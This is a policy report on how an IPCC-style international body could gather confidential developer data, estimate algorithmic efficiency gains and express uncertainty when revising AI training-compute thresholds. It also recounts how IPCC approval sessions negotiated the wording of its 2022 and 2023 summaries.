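
#### Confidential figures in aggregate

Developers could instead send their figures to a neutral office, which would publish only a combined result. Suppose five companies report yearly efficiency gains of 2.5, 3, 3, 4 and 5. The average is 3.5 and the median, the middle value, is 3. If the company with a gain of 4 falsely reports 2, the average falls to 3.1 but the median stays at 3. The office should therefore publish the median, although three companies acting together could still move it.

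Readers could check how the office combined the figures and how many companies took part, but not the figures themselves. If only two companies took part, each could work out the other's figure from the average, and if three did, any two could work out the third's by sharing their own. Statistical agencies withhold totals for this reason when too few companies contribute.

Companies could skew their figures with little need to lie, because each could choose whether to count failed experiments or the compute used to generate machine-written training text, depending on what suited it. Outsiders might notice that the combined result was far from public estimates, but they could not tell which company was responsible, or whether the public estimates were wrong. This option also conflicts most clearly with the IPCC's rule that reviewers may see unpublished sources. Many respondents to the InterAcademy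 Council's questionnaire thought authors should not use proprietary data at all.

#### A cleared subgroup

A third option is to let a few of the body's specialists examine the records under a secrecy agreement. They would work in a secure room, perhaps at the developer's offices, and see training logs, chip inventories and bills for rented computing. They would publish their method, code and checks, and a range for the efficiency gain, but no company's data. The United States Census Bureau has a similar arrangement for economists, who take an oath before using confidential business records and may publish only results that officials have cleared. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) also favour "transparent and tiered disclosure" in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, though for models of the harm AI might cause rather than for training compute.

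An outside reader could run the subgroup's code on open models to check whether it gave sensible answers, but would still have to trust the subgroup about the secret inputs. That trust would depend on who its members were, so the rules on ties to developers would matter more for the subgroup than anywhere else in the review.

A company could most easily deceive the subgroup by showing it genuine logs for some training runs and hiding others. The subgroup can check for this by comparing the logs with how much computation the company's hardware could have done. For example, 50,000 H100 chips running for ninety days at 40% of top speed perform about 1.6 × 10^26 operations. If the logs add up to only 9 × 10^25, the subgroup should ask what the chips were doing the rest of the time. The company may have a good answer, such as serving customers, and should have records to support it.

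Another check is to compare what a company tells different authorities. A developer with a model near the EU's threshold wants the AI Office to believe that it used little compute. If it also wants the threshold to stay high, it wants the review body to believe that recent models still need a lot of compute, so that progress looks slow. It cannot give the two bodies different figures for the same model if they may compare them. The founding agreement should allow that comparison even if it allows no other exchange of data.

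Neither check would reveal a method that the company had tested only on a small scale. The subgroup could interview research staff, but the staff might not mention it unprompted.

#### Replication on open models

The body could also pay independent teams to train models with old and new published methods and measure how much compute each method needs to reach the same performance. It could publish everything, including the code, training data and logs, so that any laboratory with enough money could repeat the work.

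An H100 running at 40% of its top speed would take about 69,000 hours to complete a run of 10^23 FLOP. At $2.50 an hour, an international body could afford many such runs, at roughly $170,000 each. A run of 10^25 FLOP would cost about $17 million, so the teams would have to do most of their work well below the thresholds. Gundlach's team found that efficiency gains depend heavily on the size of the run, so small experiments could miss much of the gain near the thresholds.

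Developers could distort this evidence too. One might release an open model but describe only part of its training, or not mention that it was trained on the answers of a larger, closed model. The open model would then look very efficient because nobody had counted the compute used to train the larger one. Researchers who followed the published recipe would get a worse model, which would be a fairly clear warning, but it would be harder to tell whether the developer had hidden something or they had made a mistake.

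#### Combining the options

The cleared subgroup is the only one of the four that can both find out what leading developers currently do and question their figures, so it should produce the main estimate. But the body should require it to publish a second estimate that uses the same method and draws only on public sources and replications.

Suppose the public evidence implied a threefold yearly gain and the secret records implied a fivefold one. After a year, a threshold of 10^25 FLOP should then fall to 3.3 × 10^24 on the first estimate and to 2 × 10^24 on the second. Readers could check the first figure but would have to trust the subgroup for the rest of the reduction. If the two estimates were close, the secrecy would hardly matter. If they were far apart for several reviews in a row and later publications did not support the secret figure, governments would have good reason to replace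 the subgroup or re-examine what developers had shown it.

Some developers would refuse access, or their governments would forbid it. The body should then name those developers, use outside estimates of their compute and widen its range to reflect the missing data. It should also decide in advance which end of the wider range to recommend. If missing data always left the threshold unchanged, a developer that opposed a lower one could block it by withholding data.

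## Estimating efficiency gains and stating the uncertainty

After gathering evidence, the experts have to estimate how much less compute developers need each year to reach the same performance, and tell governments how uncertain that estimate is. Published estimates range from about 1.6-fold to 60-fold a year. Adjusting the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP for two years of these gains would lower it to about 4 × 10^24 at the slowest rate and about 3 × 10^21 at the fastest.

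### How researchers measure the gain

The simplest way to track efficiency gains is to pick a test score and measure how the least training compute used to reach it falls over time. Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) gives an example in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B beat the company's Qwen2.5-72B, released seven and a half months earlier, with about a tenth of the training compute. That is an efficiency gain of about fortyfold a year.

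This method is unreliable when there are few models to compare. GPT-5 appeared about a month after Grok 4 and performed about as well on roughly a fifth of the compute. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho notes that this pair implies a yearly efficiency gain of 5^12, or about 240 million times.

Other researchers fit one equation to many models. The equation relates each model's performance to its training compute and release date, and they count the part that depends on the date as algorithmic progress. This approach uses more data, but compute has grown as methods have improved, so the result depends on how the equation separates their effects.

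Researchers can also train models with old and new methods side by side, so they know what caused any difference. But large runs are expensive, and the recent published experiments used at most a millionth of the compute specified in the EU's threshold.

The estimated gain also depends on which test score is used. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* explains that early models can reach an easy score by using more compute, so better algorithms seem to matter little. Early models might have needed almost unlimited compute to reach a hard score, in which case nearly all the improvement is attributed to algorithms. A threshold review body should therefore choose the score before anyone calculates the gain.

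### What the main studies found

The most widely quoted estimate of efficiency gains, about threefold a year, comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models*. Ho's team used published or newly measured results for 231 models from 2012 to 2023 on standard tests of predicting text. Their equation treats each year's progress as if it made every model and every training set larger by a constant percentage. They estimated that the compute needed for a given result halved every 8.4 months (95% interval 4.5 to 14.3 months), which is a 2.7-fold gain per year (range 1.8 to 6.4).

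The study covers only pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from text, and not post-training, the later stages in which developers teach the model to follow instructions or to reason. Ho has since used updated data to report a much wider interval, from 1.5-fold to 64-fold. He also calls an objection by the researcher Parker Whitfill "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal". The equation assumes that all developers had equally good methods at any given date, and without that assumption growth might be as much as nine times slower.

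In their December 2025 paper, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho and colleagues arrived at about sixfold a year. They combined 38 tests into one capability scale and related it to training compute (F) with the equation

capability = k × log(F) + b

Here k is the capability that extra compute brings, and b is the quality of the methods and data. The estimate of k comes from comparing models of different sizes that Meta trained with the same recipe, in three generations of its Llama family. The average k was 0.168. Among leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the yearly efficiency gain was a factor of e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168), or about 6.

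The estimate of k is based on only twelve models. The first two Llama generations give fivefold and fourfold yearly gains, while Llama 3.1 gives a twentyfold gain, and the researchers could not explain the difference. They put the full range at 1 to 50. When they followed the models with the best methods instead of those with the highest scores, they got a ninefold gain, with a range of 3 to 40.

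Scher studied how quickly other developers can catch up with a capability that someone has already reached. Among models from 2023 to 2025, he tracked the minimum compute needed to reach each of twelve score levels on an index that averages ten tests. The median of the twelve yearly efficiency gains was 16-fold. A weighted average, using weights he chose, was 57-fold, which he rounded to 60.

The higher figure depends heavily on one level, where six models over seven months imply a gain of 30,000-fold a year. Without that level, the weighted average would be about 25-fold. Commenters also objected that newer models are more likely to have been trained for the tests, and that models that reason at length use extra compute when they answer. Scher accepted that training for the tests was an important limitation. MIRI gives his overall estimate as 20-fold, with an 80% interval of 2 to 200.

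The lowest estimates come from experiments. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, by Hans Gundlach's team, describes training small models with and without particular improvements, most of which saved little compute. The large gain came from the transformer, the design behind most current language models, and it grew with scale. The transformer was about 6 times as efficient as the LSTM, an older design, at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16.

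Gundlach's team extrapolated these results to about 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, the level the trend for notable models had reached by 2023, and added estimates for other improvements. They estimated a total gain of 3,360-fold since 2012, or about 2.1-fold a year. The extrapolation covers about five orders of magnitude, so a small error in the measured trend could change the total substantially. The experiments also exclude better training data and methods from after 2023.

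The study's estimate of progress also depends on the starting point. Gundlach's team finds that the same series of modern models improves by 63% a year relative to the LSTM but not at all relative to an ordinary transformer, over which its advantage stays at twofold. For a threshold that legislators set in 2024, the fair starting point would be the methods developers used that year.

### New estimates from 2026

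In *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026), Dwarkesh Patel and J. Han tested data as well as model design by training small models on combinations of recipes and public text collections from 2019 to 2025, using up to 10^19 FLOP. Over that period, better data cut the compute needed by a factor of 12, and better models cut it by a factor of 3.7. Measured together, the gain was a factor of 1.57 a year, with an interval of 1.49 to 1.65. They warn that their runs were too small to show many of the gains that large developers get.

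*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) separates progress shared by the whole field from the advantages of individual companies. Across 809 models, shared progress cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.5 between early 2023 and late 2024, or very roughly 3.4-fold a year. But the least compute any major developer used to reach a fairly modest score fell 50-fold over about two years, or about 8,000-fold when small developers are included.

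The gap between 7.5 and 8,000 matters for a threshold because regulators have to worry about the most efficient developer that might build a dangerous model. A threshold based on the average across the field would be too high for that developer, but one based on the minimum would depend on whichever model had the luckiest test result or the most badly underestimated compute.

The gain also varies between abilities. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) estimates the score a developer could expect to reach with a given amount of pre-training compute. On four of six tests, the relationship between compute and score in earlier models also held for later ones, but in mathematics the score attainable with the same compute kept rising. A body that tracked mathematics would therefore lower its threshold faster than one that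 tracked most of the other tests.

Two estimates from outside these studies are close to the traditional figure. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, guessed a gain of about fourfold a year in 2025, according to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*. Tadepalli reports that better algorithms make open models about 3.2 times cheaper to run each year at the same test score, with a 90% interval of 1.54 to 6.75. The second figure is only a rough check because it measures the cost of running a model, not the compute used to train it.

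Ho's best guess is now that efficiency, including gains from post-training, improves about tenfold a year, with an 80% interval of 2-fold to 50-fold. He adds that this guess might change from day to day for trivial reasons.

### Which gain matters for a threshold

Much of the disagreement arises because the studies measure different things. The 2024 study and the two sets of experiments measure improvements in pre-training. Scher's estimate covers anything that lets a developer match an existing model with less compute, including distillation, in which a smaller model is trained on a larger one's outputs. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the larger model's capabilities with about 3% of the training compute.

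Scher's question is the right one for a threshold meant to track a fixed level of danger. If one company builds a model that can plan a serious cyberattack, the regulator needs to know how little compute the next company will need to match it, whether by inventing a better method or copying the first model's answers. Pre-training estimates are therefore probably too low for this purpose. But the catch-up estimates are less reliable, and some of the gain would disappear if developers stopped others from learning from their models.

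Post-training also improves performance. Ho and a colleague estimated in 2025 that it improved the first reasoning models as much on some tests as a tenfold increase in pre-training compute would have. Studies of pre-training leave this gain out, and developers publish too little about post-training compute for anyone to measure its yearly trend.

### From a yearly gain to a new threshold

With a yearly gain of g, the efficiency-adjusted threshold after t years is

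C(t) = C0 / g^t

where C0 is the original threshold. At sixfold a year, for example, a threshold of 10^25 FLOP should fall after two years to 10^25 ÷ 36, or about 2.8 × 10^23.

| Estimate | Yearly gain | Stated range | 10^25 FLOP after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han, small experiments | 1.57 | 1.49 to 1.65 | 4.1 × 10^24 |
| Gundlach's team, extrapolated experiments | 2.1 | None given | 2.3 × 10^24 |
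| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | 3 | 1.8 to 6.4, later 1.5 to 64 | 1.1 × 10^24 |
| Ho and colleagues, combined tests | 6 | 1 to 50 | 2.8 × 10^23 |
| Epoch AI, Ho's best guess | 10 | 2 to 50 | 1.0 × 10^23 |
| MIRI, median | 16 | 2 to 200, around an overall guess of 20 | 3.9 × 10^22 |
| MIRI, weighted average | 60 | As above | 2.8 × 10^21 |

Sixteen H100 chips would need more than two years to reach the threefold figure of 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP, but only about two days to reach the sixtyfold figure. A regulator would still be dealing with fairly large projects at the threefold figure, but would have to watch small businesses and university departments at the sixtyfold one. *The Closing Window* warns that if a single consumer chip were enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model, regulating compute would probably stop working.

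Uncertainty about g also compounds. If g is between 2 and 50, the highest and lowest thresholds are 25 times apart after one year and 625 times apart after two.

The formula assumes that C0 was right when legislators chose it. If a developer could already have built a dangerous model with 2 × 10^24 FLOP, a threshold of 10^25 started out five times too high, and the formula keeps it five times too high.

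It also assumes that g is the same every year. Gundlach's results suggest that progress is uneven, with long periods of small improvements and an occasional large jump such as the transformer. Ho and colleagues found that the capabilities of leading models improved almost twice as fast after April 2024 as before. That figure includes the effect of extra compute, but it is still a reason not to rely on a ten-year average.

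The most troublesome assumption is that g is the same for large and small training runs. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) illustrates the problem with an extreme case in which better algorithms help only developers with enough compute to exploit them. In that case, a gain measured at 10^25 FLOP would be of little use in predicting what somebody could do with 10^22. Lowering the threshold by the formula would then cover many small projects that could not build anything dangerous.

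A ban on large training runs could change the gain itself. If developers find their best improvements by training ever larger models, a cap would slow those improvements, and the threshold would not need to fall as fast. But the same paper suggests that developers who could not use more compute might look for algorithms that work well in small runs. The body should therefore measure g again after a ban takes effect.

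Like any training threshold, the result also ignores the extra compute that a model uses when it answers questions.

### The IPCC's vocabulary for uncertainty

IPCC authors have to describe evidence of very uneven quality to governments that read every word. Their rules for doing this are in the *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010), which came out of a meeting of all three working groups. The Sixth Assessment Report used the same system.

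Authors can attach two kinds of label to a finding. One is confidence, a judgement about how well founded the finding is. SCNAT's *Consistent Treatment of Uncertainties in the IPCC* summarises confidence as reflecting the type, amount, quality and consistency of the evidence. Authors rate the evidence as limited, medium or robust and the agreement as low, medium or high, then use these ratings to choose one of five confidence levels, from very low to very high. According to the note, they should not treat confidence as a probability.

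The other label, likelihood, does express a probability. Authors use it when they can quantify the uncertainty with statistics, models or a structured survey of experts.

| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

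Authors may also use "extremely likely" for 95–100%, "more likely than not" for anything above 50%, and "extremely unlikely" for 0–5%. The ranges overlap, so an event with a probability of 95% is "likely" as well as "very likely". Authors should choose the most precise term that the evidence supports.

The note discourages low-confidence findings unless they concern something important, in which case authors should explain why they included them. It also warns that groups tend to converge on one view and become too sure of it.

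The IPCC's estimates of climate sensitivity show how this works for a number that experts dispute. Climate sensitivity is the long-run warming that a doubling of carbon dioxide would cause. AR5 gave a likely range of 1.5 to 4.5°C but no best estimate, because different kinds of evidence pointed to different values. The evidence had improved by AR6, which gave a best estimate of 3°C and a likely range of 2.5 to 4°C. A threshold review body would find it much harder to go eight years without a best estimate, because regulators would have to apply some threshold in the meantime.

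### Applying the vocabulary to efficiency gains

A threshold review body might write findings like the following. They are illustrations, and no such body has issued them.

- *Illustration 1:* "The training compute that language models need for a fixed level of performance has fallen since 2012 (robust evidence, high agreement, very high confidence)."
- *Illustration 2:* "Improvements in pre-training alone have likely (66–100% probability) reduced that compute by a factor of between 1.5 and 6 a year (medium confidence)."
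- *Illustration 3:* "Between 2023 and 2025, the compute needed to match an existing model fell by a factor of between 2 and 50 a year (limited evidence, low agreement, low confidence)."

The first statement should be uncontroversial, since every study in the table found a fall despite using different methods. The second leaves out some of the published intervals, so it is worded as "likely" rather than "very likely". Patel and Han's much narrower range covers only the uncertainty within their own small experiments, not the possibility that large runs behave differently.

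AR5 made a similar allowance. Its climate models gave a range for future warming that in theory contained nine out of ten outcomes, but the report called that range only "likely" because all the models might share the same faults. Efficiency studies often share data, so the same caution seems right for them.

The third illustration is the most useful for setting a threshold but has the weakest support. It includes no likelihood because the experts would have little basis for choosing one. Under the IPCC's guidance, the body could still publish it as a matter of major concern, but should explain the low confidence alongside it.

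Experts can also make their estimates easier to check by attaching a dated forecast. Scher noted that a DeepSeek model that scored about 66 on his index in September 2025 had needed an estimated 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP. He predicted that a year later some model would reach 65 with about 1.9 × 10^23 FLOP (80% interval 1.9 × 10^22 to 1.9 × 10^24). A body that collected such forecasts could see at the next review whose estimates had been accurate. It would need to keep the old test available, because a change in how the index calculates scores would spoil the comparison.

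### How readers misunderstand the terms

In *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change* (2009), the psychologist David Budescu and his colleagues Stephen Broomell and Han-Hui Por tested whether the public understands the likelihood scale. They showed 223 volunteers sentences from the IPCC's Fourth Assessment Report and asked what probabilities its authors had in mind. Some volunteers saw only the words, others could look at the IPCC's table of terms, and others saw the numerical range inside the sentence.

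People tended to read the terms as closer to 50% than the IPCC intended, taking "very likely" to mean well below 90% and "very unlikely" to mean well above 10%. Access to the table did little to correct this, but readers who saw the numbers in the sentence itself gave answers closer to the official ranges and distinguished the terms more clearly.

In a later survey of Americans, Budescu's team found that people's readings of the terms also varied with their political views and their beliefs about climate change. Adding numbers to the terms helped people on both sides. The team repeated the work with more than 10,000 people in 24 countries and 17 languages in *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world* (2014). The pull towards 50% appeared across the samples, and numbers again reduced it, but many answers still fell outside the IPCC's ranges.

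Suppose a threshold review body called it "very unlikely" that the yearly gain exceeds fiftyfold. A minister who read this as a 30% chance might push for a much lower threshold than the finding justifies. Another who read "very likely" as 65% might dismiss a well-supported warning. The participants in these studies were members of the public, and officials who use the scale every day probably interpret it more accurately. But legislators, judges and company lawyers would also read the findings, and most of them would be new to the scale.

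IPCC summaries usually explain the scale in a footnote. A threshold review body should put the percentage next to the term every time, as in the second illustration. It should also give the result in FLOP so that readers don't have to apply the formula. Using Ho's best guess, for example, it could write that there is an 80% chance that a threshold of 10^25 FLOP should fall to between 2 × 10^23 and 5 × 10^24 after one year.

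Wording affects how people judge a risk even when the odds are the same. The 2010 guidance note points out that people react more negatively to a 10% chance of dying than to a 90% chance of surviving. In the same way, a threshold sounds safer when it is described as having a 90% chance of being low enough than when it is described as having a 10% chance of missing a dangerous model, so the body should state both figures.

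### Choosing one point in the range

Even if every expert accepted the range from 2 × 10^23 to 5 × 10^24 FLOP, governments would need one number for the law.

The median is the simplest choice. With Ho's best guess, it gives 10^24 FLOP after one year, and the threshold is as likely to be too high as too low. One extreme estimate cannot move a median much. But choosing the median treats missing a dangerous model as no worse than burdening a harmless one, and many governments would disagree.

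They could instead use a cautious bound, such as the gain that experts think has only a 10% chance of being exceeded. In this example, that gain is fiftyfold, which gives a threshold of 2 × 10^23. This offers more protection, but the threshold falls whenever the experts become less certain, even if algorithms have not improved any faster. That would usefully encourage developers to share data that narrowed the range, but it would also give them reason to complain that they faced stricter rules because the experts knew too little.

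A cautious bound on efficiency gains produces absurd thresholds if the body keeps applying it without new measurements. At an assumed gain of fiftyfold a year, a threshold of 10^25 FLOP would fall after five years to about 3 × 10^16 FLOP, which one H100 chip can perform in about half a minute. At each review, the body should measure efficiency again using the latest models and start from the result.

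The third rule is to minimise expected harm. Suppose the harm from a wrong threshold grows in proportion to the error on a logarithmic scale, so that a threshold 100 times too high does twice as much harm as one 10 times too high. Let a be the harm from missing dangerous models for each factor of ten by which the threshold is too high, and b the harm from burdening harmless models for each factor of ten by which it is too low. Expected harm is then lowest if the assumed efficiency gain is at the percentile a ÷ (a + b) of the experts' distribution. If missing dangerous models is three times as harmful as burdening harmless ones, that is 3 ÷ 4, or the 75th percentile.

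The table applies this to Ho's best guess, on the assumption that his uncertainty follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale.

| Rule | Gain assumed | 10^25 FLOP after one year | Cost of too high a threshold, relative to too low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 10 | 1.0 × 10^24 | Equal |
| Expected cost, with a = 3b | 23 | 4.3 × 10^23 | 3 times |
| Cautious bound (90th percentile) | 50 | 2.0 × 10^23 | 9 times |
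| Lenient bound (10th percentile) | 2 | 5.0 × 10^24 | One-ninth |

The last column shows that choosing the median or the cautious bound also involves a judgement about how bad each kind of error is, even if it goes unstated. A government that adopts the 90th percentile in effect treats an error that misses dangerous models as nine times as bad as an error of the same size in the other direction.

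Expected cost is the most honest of the three rules, but it requires the ratio of a to b, which the experts cannot estimate reliably. Jackson and colleagues report that researchers have not agreed on how best to model AI risks, and that the methods used for nuclear plants and aircraft transfer poorly to systems with such open-ended uses. The harm also may not rise smoothly. One catastrophe could outweigh all compliance costs combined, in which case even the 90th percentile might be too lenient.

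Governments should therefore choose the percentile and write it into the body's mandate before the experts publish a range. If they waited, each government could work out which of its companies a given percentile would cover, and argue for one that exempted them.

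## Running a line-by-line approval session

A threshold review body that copied the IPCC would need governments to agree on every sentence of its summary, even if they had fixed the percentile in advance. The IPCC gets this agreement at a meeting that lasts about a week, or two weeks when the COVID pandemic forced it online. Delegates from a hundred or more governments edit a text of about thirty pages while its authors answer questions from the podium.

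Most of what outsiders know about these meetings comes from the Earth Negotiations Bulletin, which reports on UN environmental talks and is the only news organisation allowed to watch, according to The Japan Times (2023). Quartz noted that the Bulletin's reporters can watch the sessions in the main hall but not the small informal meetings where delegates settle much of the wording. Readers can therefore learn what a government asked for in public, but often not why it conceded.

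### From the final draft to an agreed sentence

Governments could send written comments on the final draft of the SPM for AR6's mitigation report from 29 November 2021 to 30 January 2022, according to the IPCC's *Climate Change 2022* (2022). The approval session opened seven weeks after the comment period closed. Authors learn from the comments which sentences will cause trouble. De Pryck, in *Governmental Approval*, describes how authors and Bureau members then check whether they can defend each statement and whether it crosses a government's red line. They may tone down some statements in advance and decide to fight for others.

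The authors have roughly two weeks to redraft, and do the most intensive work at the venue in the last few days. Hughes reports in *The Politics of Approval* that governments often receive the new draft only a day, or even an hour, before the session. The chairs time the release deliberately, because releasing the text early gives delegations time to prepare stronger objections, while releasing it very late means the meeting starts with complaints about the lack of time to read it.

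Delegates sit in alphabetical order by country, and staff project the text onto a screen. When the chair opens a passage, the authors responsible for it come to the podium and explain which evidence in the chapters supports it. Delegates raise their country's flag to speak, and the chair presses them for exact wording. Delegates may argue that a sentence is unclear, inaccurate, unbalanced or prescriptive. De Pryck finds that most comments make the text clearer, including some from governments with an interest at stake. When nobody asks to speak, the chair treats silence as agreement and moves to the next sentence.

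If a few delegations remain unhappy, the chair sends them to a "huddle" with the authors, an informal talk at the back of the hall or in a corridor. A dispute among many delegations goes to a contact group, which has its own room and two neutral chairs, one from a developed country and one from a developing country. A contact group can last for days. The wording from either kind of meeting then returns to the plenary, which may accept it or start the argument again.

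Throughout the session, the authors judge whether each proposed change fits the chapters. At the 2022 session, India wanted a sentence to mention the role of national governments in cross-border partnerships, and the authors refused because the chapter did not support it. They gave the United States a similar answer when it wanted to add that ambitious national climate plans attract financial support. According to De Pryck, the IPCC could not override its authors on such a point without severe criticism, although authors come under strong pressure to compromise.

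IPCC authors can block unsupported wording, but they have no authority to save a well-supported sentence that governments agree to delete.

Once delegates have agreed on the last line, they check a clean copy. The working group then approves the summary and accepts the chapters, which the authors adjust where necessary to match the summary. A Synthesis Report goes through an extra stage at the same session. According to the IPCC procedures, governments approve its summary provisionally, the authors revise the longer report to match, and Bureau members who did not write the report check for consistency before governments adopt it.

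### Consensus and recorded dissent

Since 1991, the IPCC's rules have required governments to use "all best endeavours to reach consensus", as quoted by Hughes. If consensus proves impossible, "differing views shall be explained, and, upon request, recorded". The Star's *UN climate experts hold tense Bangkok meet* (2026) reports that Skea used almost the same phrase about consensus in March 2026, at the end of a session where governments had argued over the AR7 timetable.

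Under the current Principles Governing IPCC Work, differing views on scientific, technical or socio-economic matters should appear in the document itself, as appropriate, while those on policy or procedure belong in the report of the meeting. Formally, then, a single government can explain its objection to a sentence and have it recorded, but it cannot veto the sentence.

India nearly used this rule in 2022. It announced a formal reservation about a figure showing global emissions from 1990 to 2019, which it considered unrepresentative of the science. Skea, who co-chaired the working group at the time, acknowledged the statement, and the group approved the figure.

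Most governments would rather ask for a note in the minutes than be named in the published summary, which gives a chair some leverage. At the approval of Working Group I's report in Madrid in 1995, Saudi Arabia dropped an objection when it faced being the only country named in a footnote. In 2018 the United States did not block the summary on 1.5°C of warming, but it put a statement in the meeting report saying that approving the summary did not mean endorsing all the findings.

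Recording dissent works well when one or two governments object. When several large countries object from opposite sides, there may be no version of the text that is safe to publish, and deleting it becomes the easiest way to finish.

### The mitigation report of 2022

The session on AR6's mitigation report ran from 21 March to 4 April 2022. Delegates met online to approve a summary of the 3,675-page report and finished two and a half days late, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 21 March* (2022). The chairs tried to save time by introducing the text in thematic clusters and sending the hard parts to contact groups early. At the halfway point, delegates had approved 3% of the summary, compared with 22% and 10% at the same stage of the other two working groups' sessions.

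By 31 March, with one scheduled day left, delegates had completed less than a fifth of the work. The chairs added a fourth plenary that day over the objections of five countries, many of which said their delegates were exhausted. Skea told delegates the next day that he had seen nothing like it in three terms at the IPCC, and that the session felt more like an academic seminar. From midnight on 2 April, the chairs imposed a cycle of three hours' work and one hour's rest. Delegates finished on the evening of 3 April, in their sixth plenary in a row.

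Poor connections and awkward time zones contributed to the problem, and delegates could not meet in person to settle points privately. A few countries also wanted major changes, and many others asked for more detail. The summary grew by about twenty pages and 32 footnotes.

| Subject | What delegates disputed | What they agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Emissions growth since 2010 | The draft called it the highest increase "recorded in human history"; China pointed out that records began in 1970 | "The highest increase in average decadal emissions on record" |
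| Emissions from land use | India wanted figures from national inventories, which gave an estimate about 5.5 billion tonnes of CO2 lower than the authors' models | The authors kept the models and a footnote explained why the methods differ |
| Climate lawsuits | India wanted the text to say that the growth was mainly in some developed countries | Lawsuits are growing, with many in developed countries and a much smaller proportion in developing ones |
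| Investment in cutting emissions | China insisted on the labels "developed" and "developing"; the United States rejected them | Nothing; the Bureau withdrew the figure |

The dispute over emissions growth was easy to settle because China had a factual point and the authors could correct the sentence. The land use dispute was harder because both methods were defensible but gave different numbers. A footnote let India show that its method was valid without changing the authors' figure.

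The investment figure was dropped because governments could not agree on how to group countries, and no footnote could resolve the dispute. The first version grouped countries as developed and developing, terms that carry obligations in the climate treaties. The authors offered a version arranged by region, which the United States preferred and thirteen other countries supported. China, backed by Bolivia and Ecuador, would not accept it. Skea said, with growing frustration, that the IPCC had lost the figure "due to four words". The chapters still contained the evidence, but ministers who read only the summary would not see it.

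### The synthesis report of 2023

A year later governments met in person in Interlaken, Switzerland, to approve the Synthesis Report. More than 650 people from 135 countries registered, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–19 March 2023* (2023). The meeting was due to end on Friday 17 March. Delegates began evening sessions on Tuesday, worked until two in the morning on Thursday and continued around the clock from Friday. They provisionally approved the last line on Sunday morning, adopted the longer report page by page that afternoon, and finished at 7:35 pm, two days late. The IPCC's procedures allow five to seven working days, and the organisers had scheduled five.

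No single delegation dominated this time, according to IISD, which publishes the Bulletin. Quartz reported that Finland wanted to name fossil fuels as the root cause of climate change and that Saudi Arabia opposed it. The approved summary attributes climate change to human activities, "principally through emissions of greenhouse gases". That wording is accurate but omits Finland's point. Quartz also reported that Norway weakened language on emission cuts, so the pressure did not come only from the governments that campaigners usually blame.

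EcoWatch's *How National Negotiators Influenced the Final Text* reports that negotiators also disputed the finding that emissions must fall 60% by 2035 for an even chance of holding warming to 1.5°C. The figure stayed in the text as part of a table that gives its range of 49% to 77% and the cuts for other years and for 2°C, so governments could accept it as one entry among several.

### Tactics in the room

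Time is the chair's main resource. Experienced chairs told Hughes that they go slowly at first and let delegates have their say, then use the trust this builds to speed up once everyone feels the deadline. Chairs can schedule the worst disputes early to leave time for a contact group, and ask a Bureau member whom both sides trust to run the discussion. Postponing disputes can go badly. Working Group II left hard passages until late in its session on the Fourth Assessment Report, and some participants called it one of the worst meetings they had attended.

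Delegates can also use time to get their way. A government that wants a passage removed can keep objecting until the others would rather lose it than stay another night. It can also weaken a passage by repeatedly asking for the same qualifier. In the 2022 session, Saudi Arabia asked at least seven times for "unabated" before references to emissions or fossil fuels, which would leave room for fuels burned with carbon capture. A blunter method is to skip a huddle and then reopen its text in plenary on the grounds of not having taken part. The Saudi delegation did this in Madrid, and the lead author Ben Santer lost his temper with its leader. Delegates who frequently do this lose the goodwill they need for other disputes.

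Confidence ratings are also open to pressure. In 2022 India asked the authors to replace "reducing" emissions with "addressing" them in one sentence. The authors kept "reducing" but lowered the confidence from high to medium. They also raised the rating of a sentence about costs to fossil fuel exporting countries after Saudi Arabia asked for high confidence. The Bulletin's account does not cover how well the chapters supported each change. A threshold review body should require its authors to show the supporting evidence on screen before they change a rating, because readers can't rely on ratings that delegates can bargain over in a dispute about wording.

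Authors have fewer tactics. They can ask for time to consult colleagues, offer their own compromise or appeal to delegates to respect the science. As a last resort, they can threaten to leave. The philosopher John Broome, who helped write AR5's Synthesis Report, recalled that delegates nearly deleted a paragraph on climate justice but became more cooperative when its authors said they would resign.

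### Small delegations at three in the morning

Of the 177 countries that attended at least one of the synthesis approvals for which Hughes had records, 59% sent a single delegate on average. One person cannot attend a contact group and the plenary at once, or stay awake for a session that runs through the night. A small delegation can still speak often, though. India, whose delegates know the procedure very well, has averaged fewer than three delegates but spoke far more often in AR6 than Japan, which has averaged fifteen. In the three AR6 working group sessions, the European Union and its members, India, Saudi Arabia and the United States made 59% of the recorded interventions.

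Since the chair treats silence as agreement, delegates who have left to sleep or catch a flight are counted as agreeing to whatever the remaining delegates decide. This happened at the meeting in Hangzhou that agreed the AR7 outlines. The meeting ran over, and many of the smallest delegations were absent when governments took the final decisions, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 24–28 February 2025* (2025).

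The chair cannot tell whether a delegation missed a huddle because it had too few staff or stayed away on purpose. In 2022, Bolivia reopened text on country groups that a contact group had already agreed on, because Bolivia had missed the discussion. The chair can hardly refuse such a request without punishing the smallest delegations.

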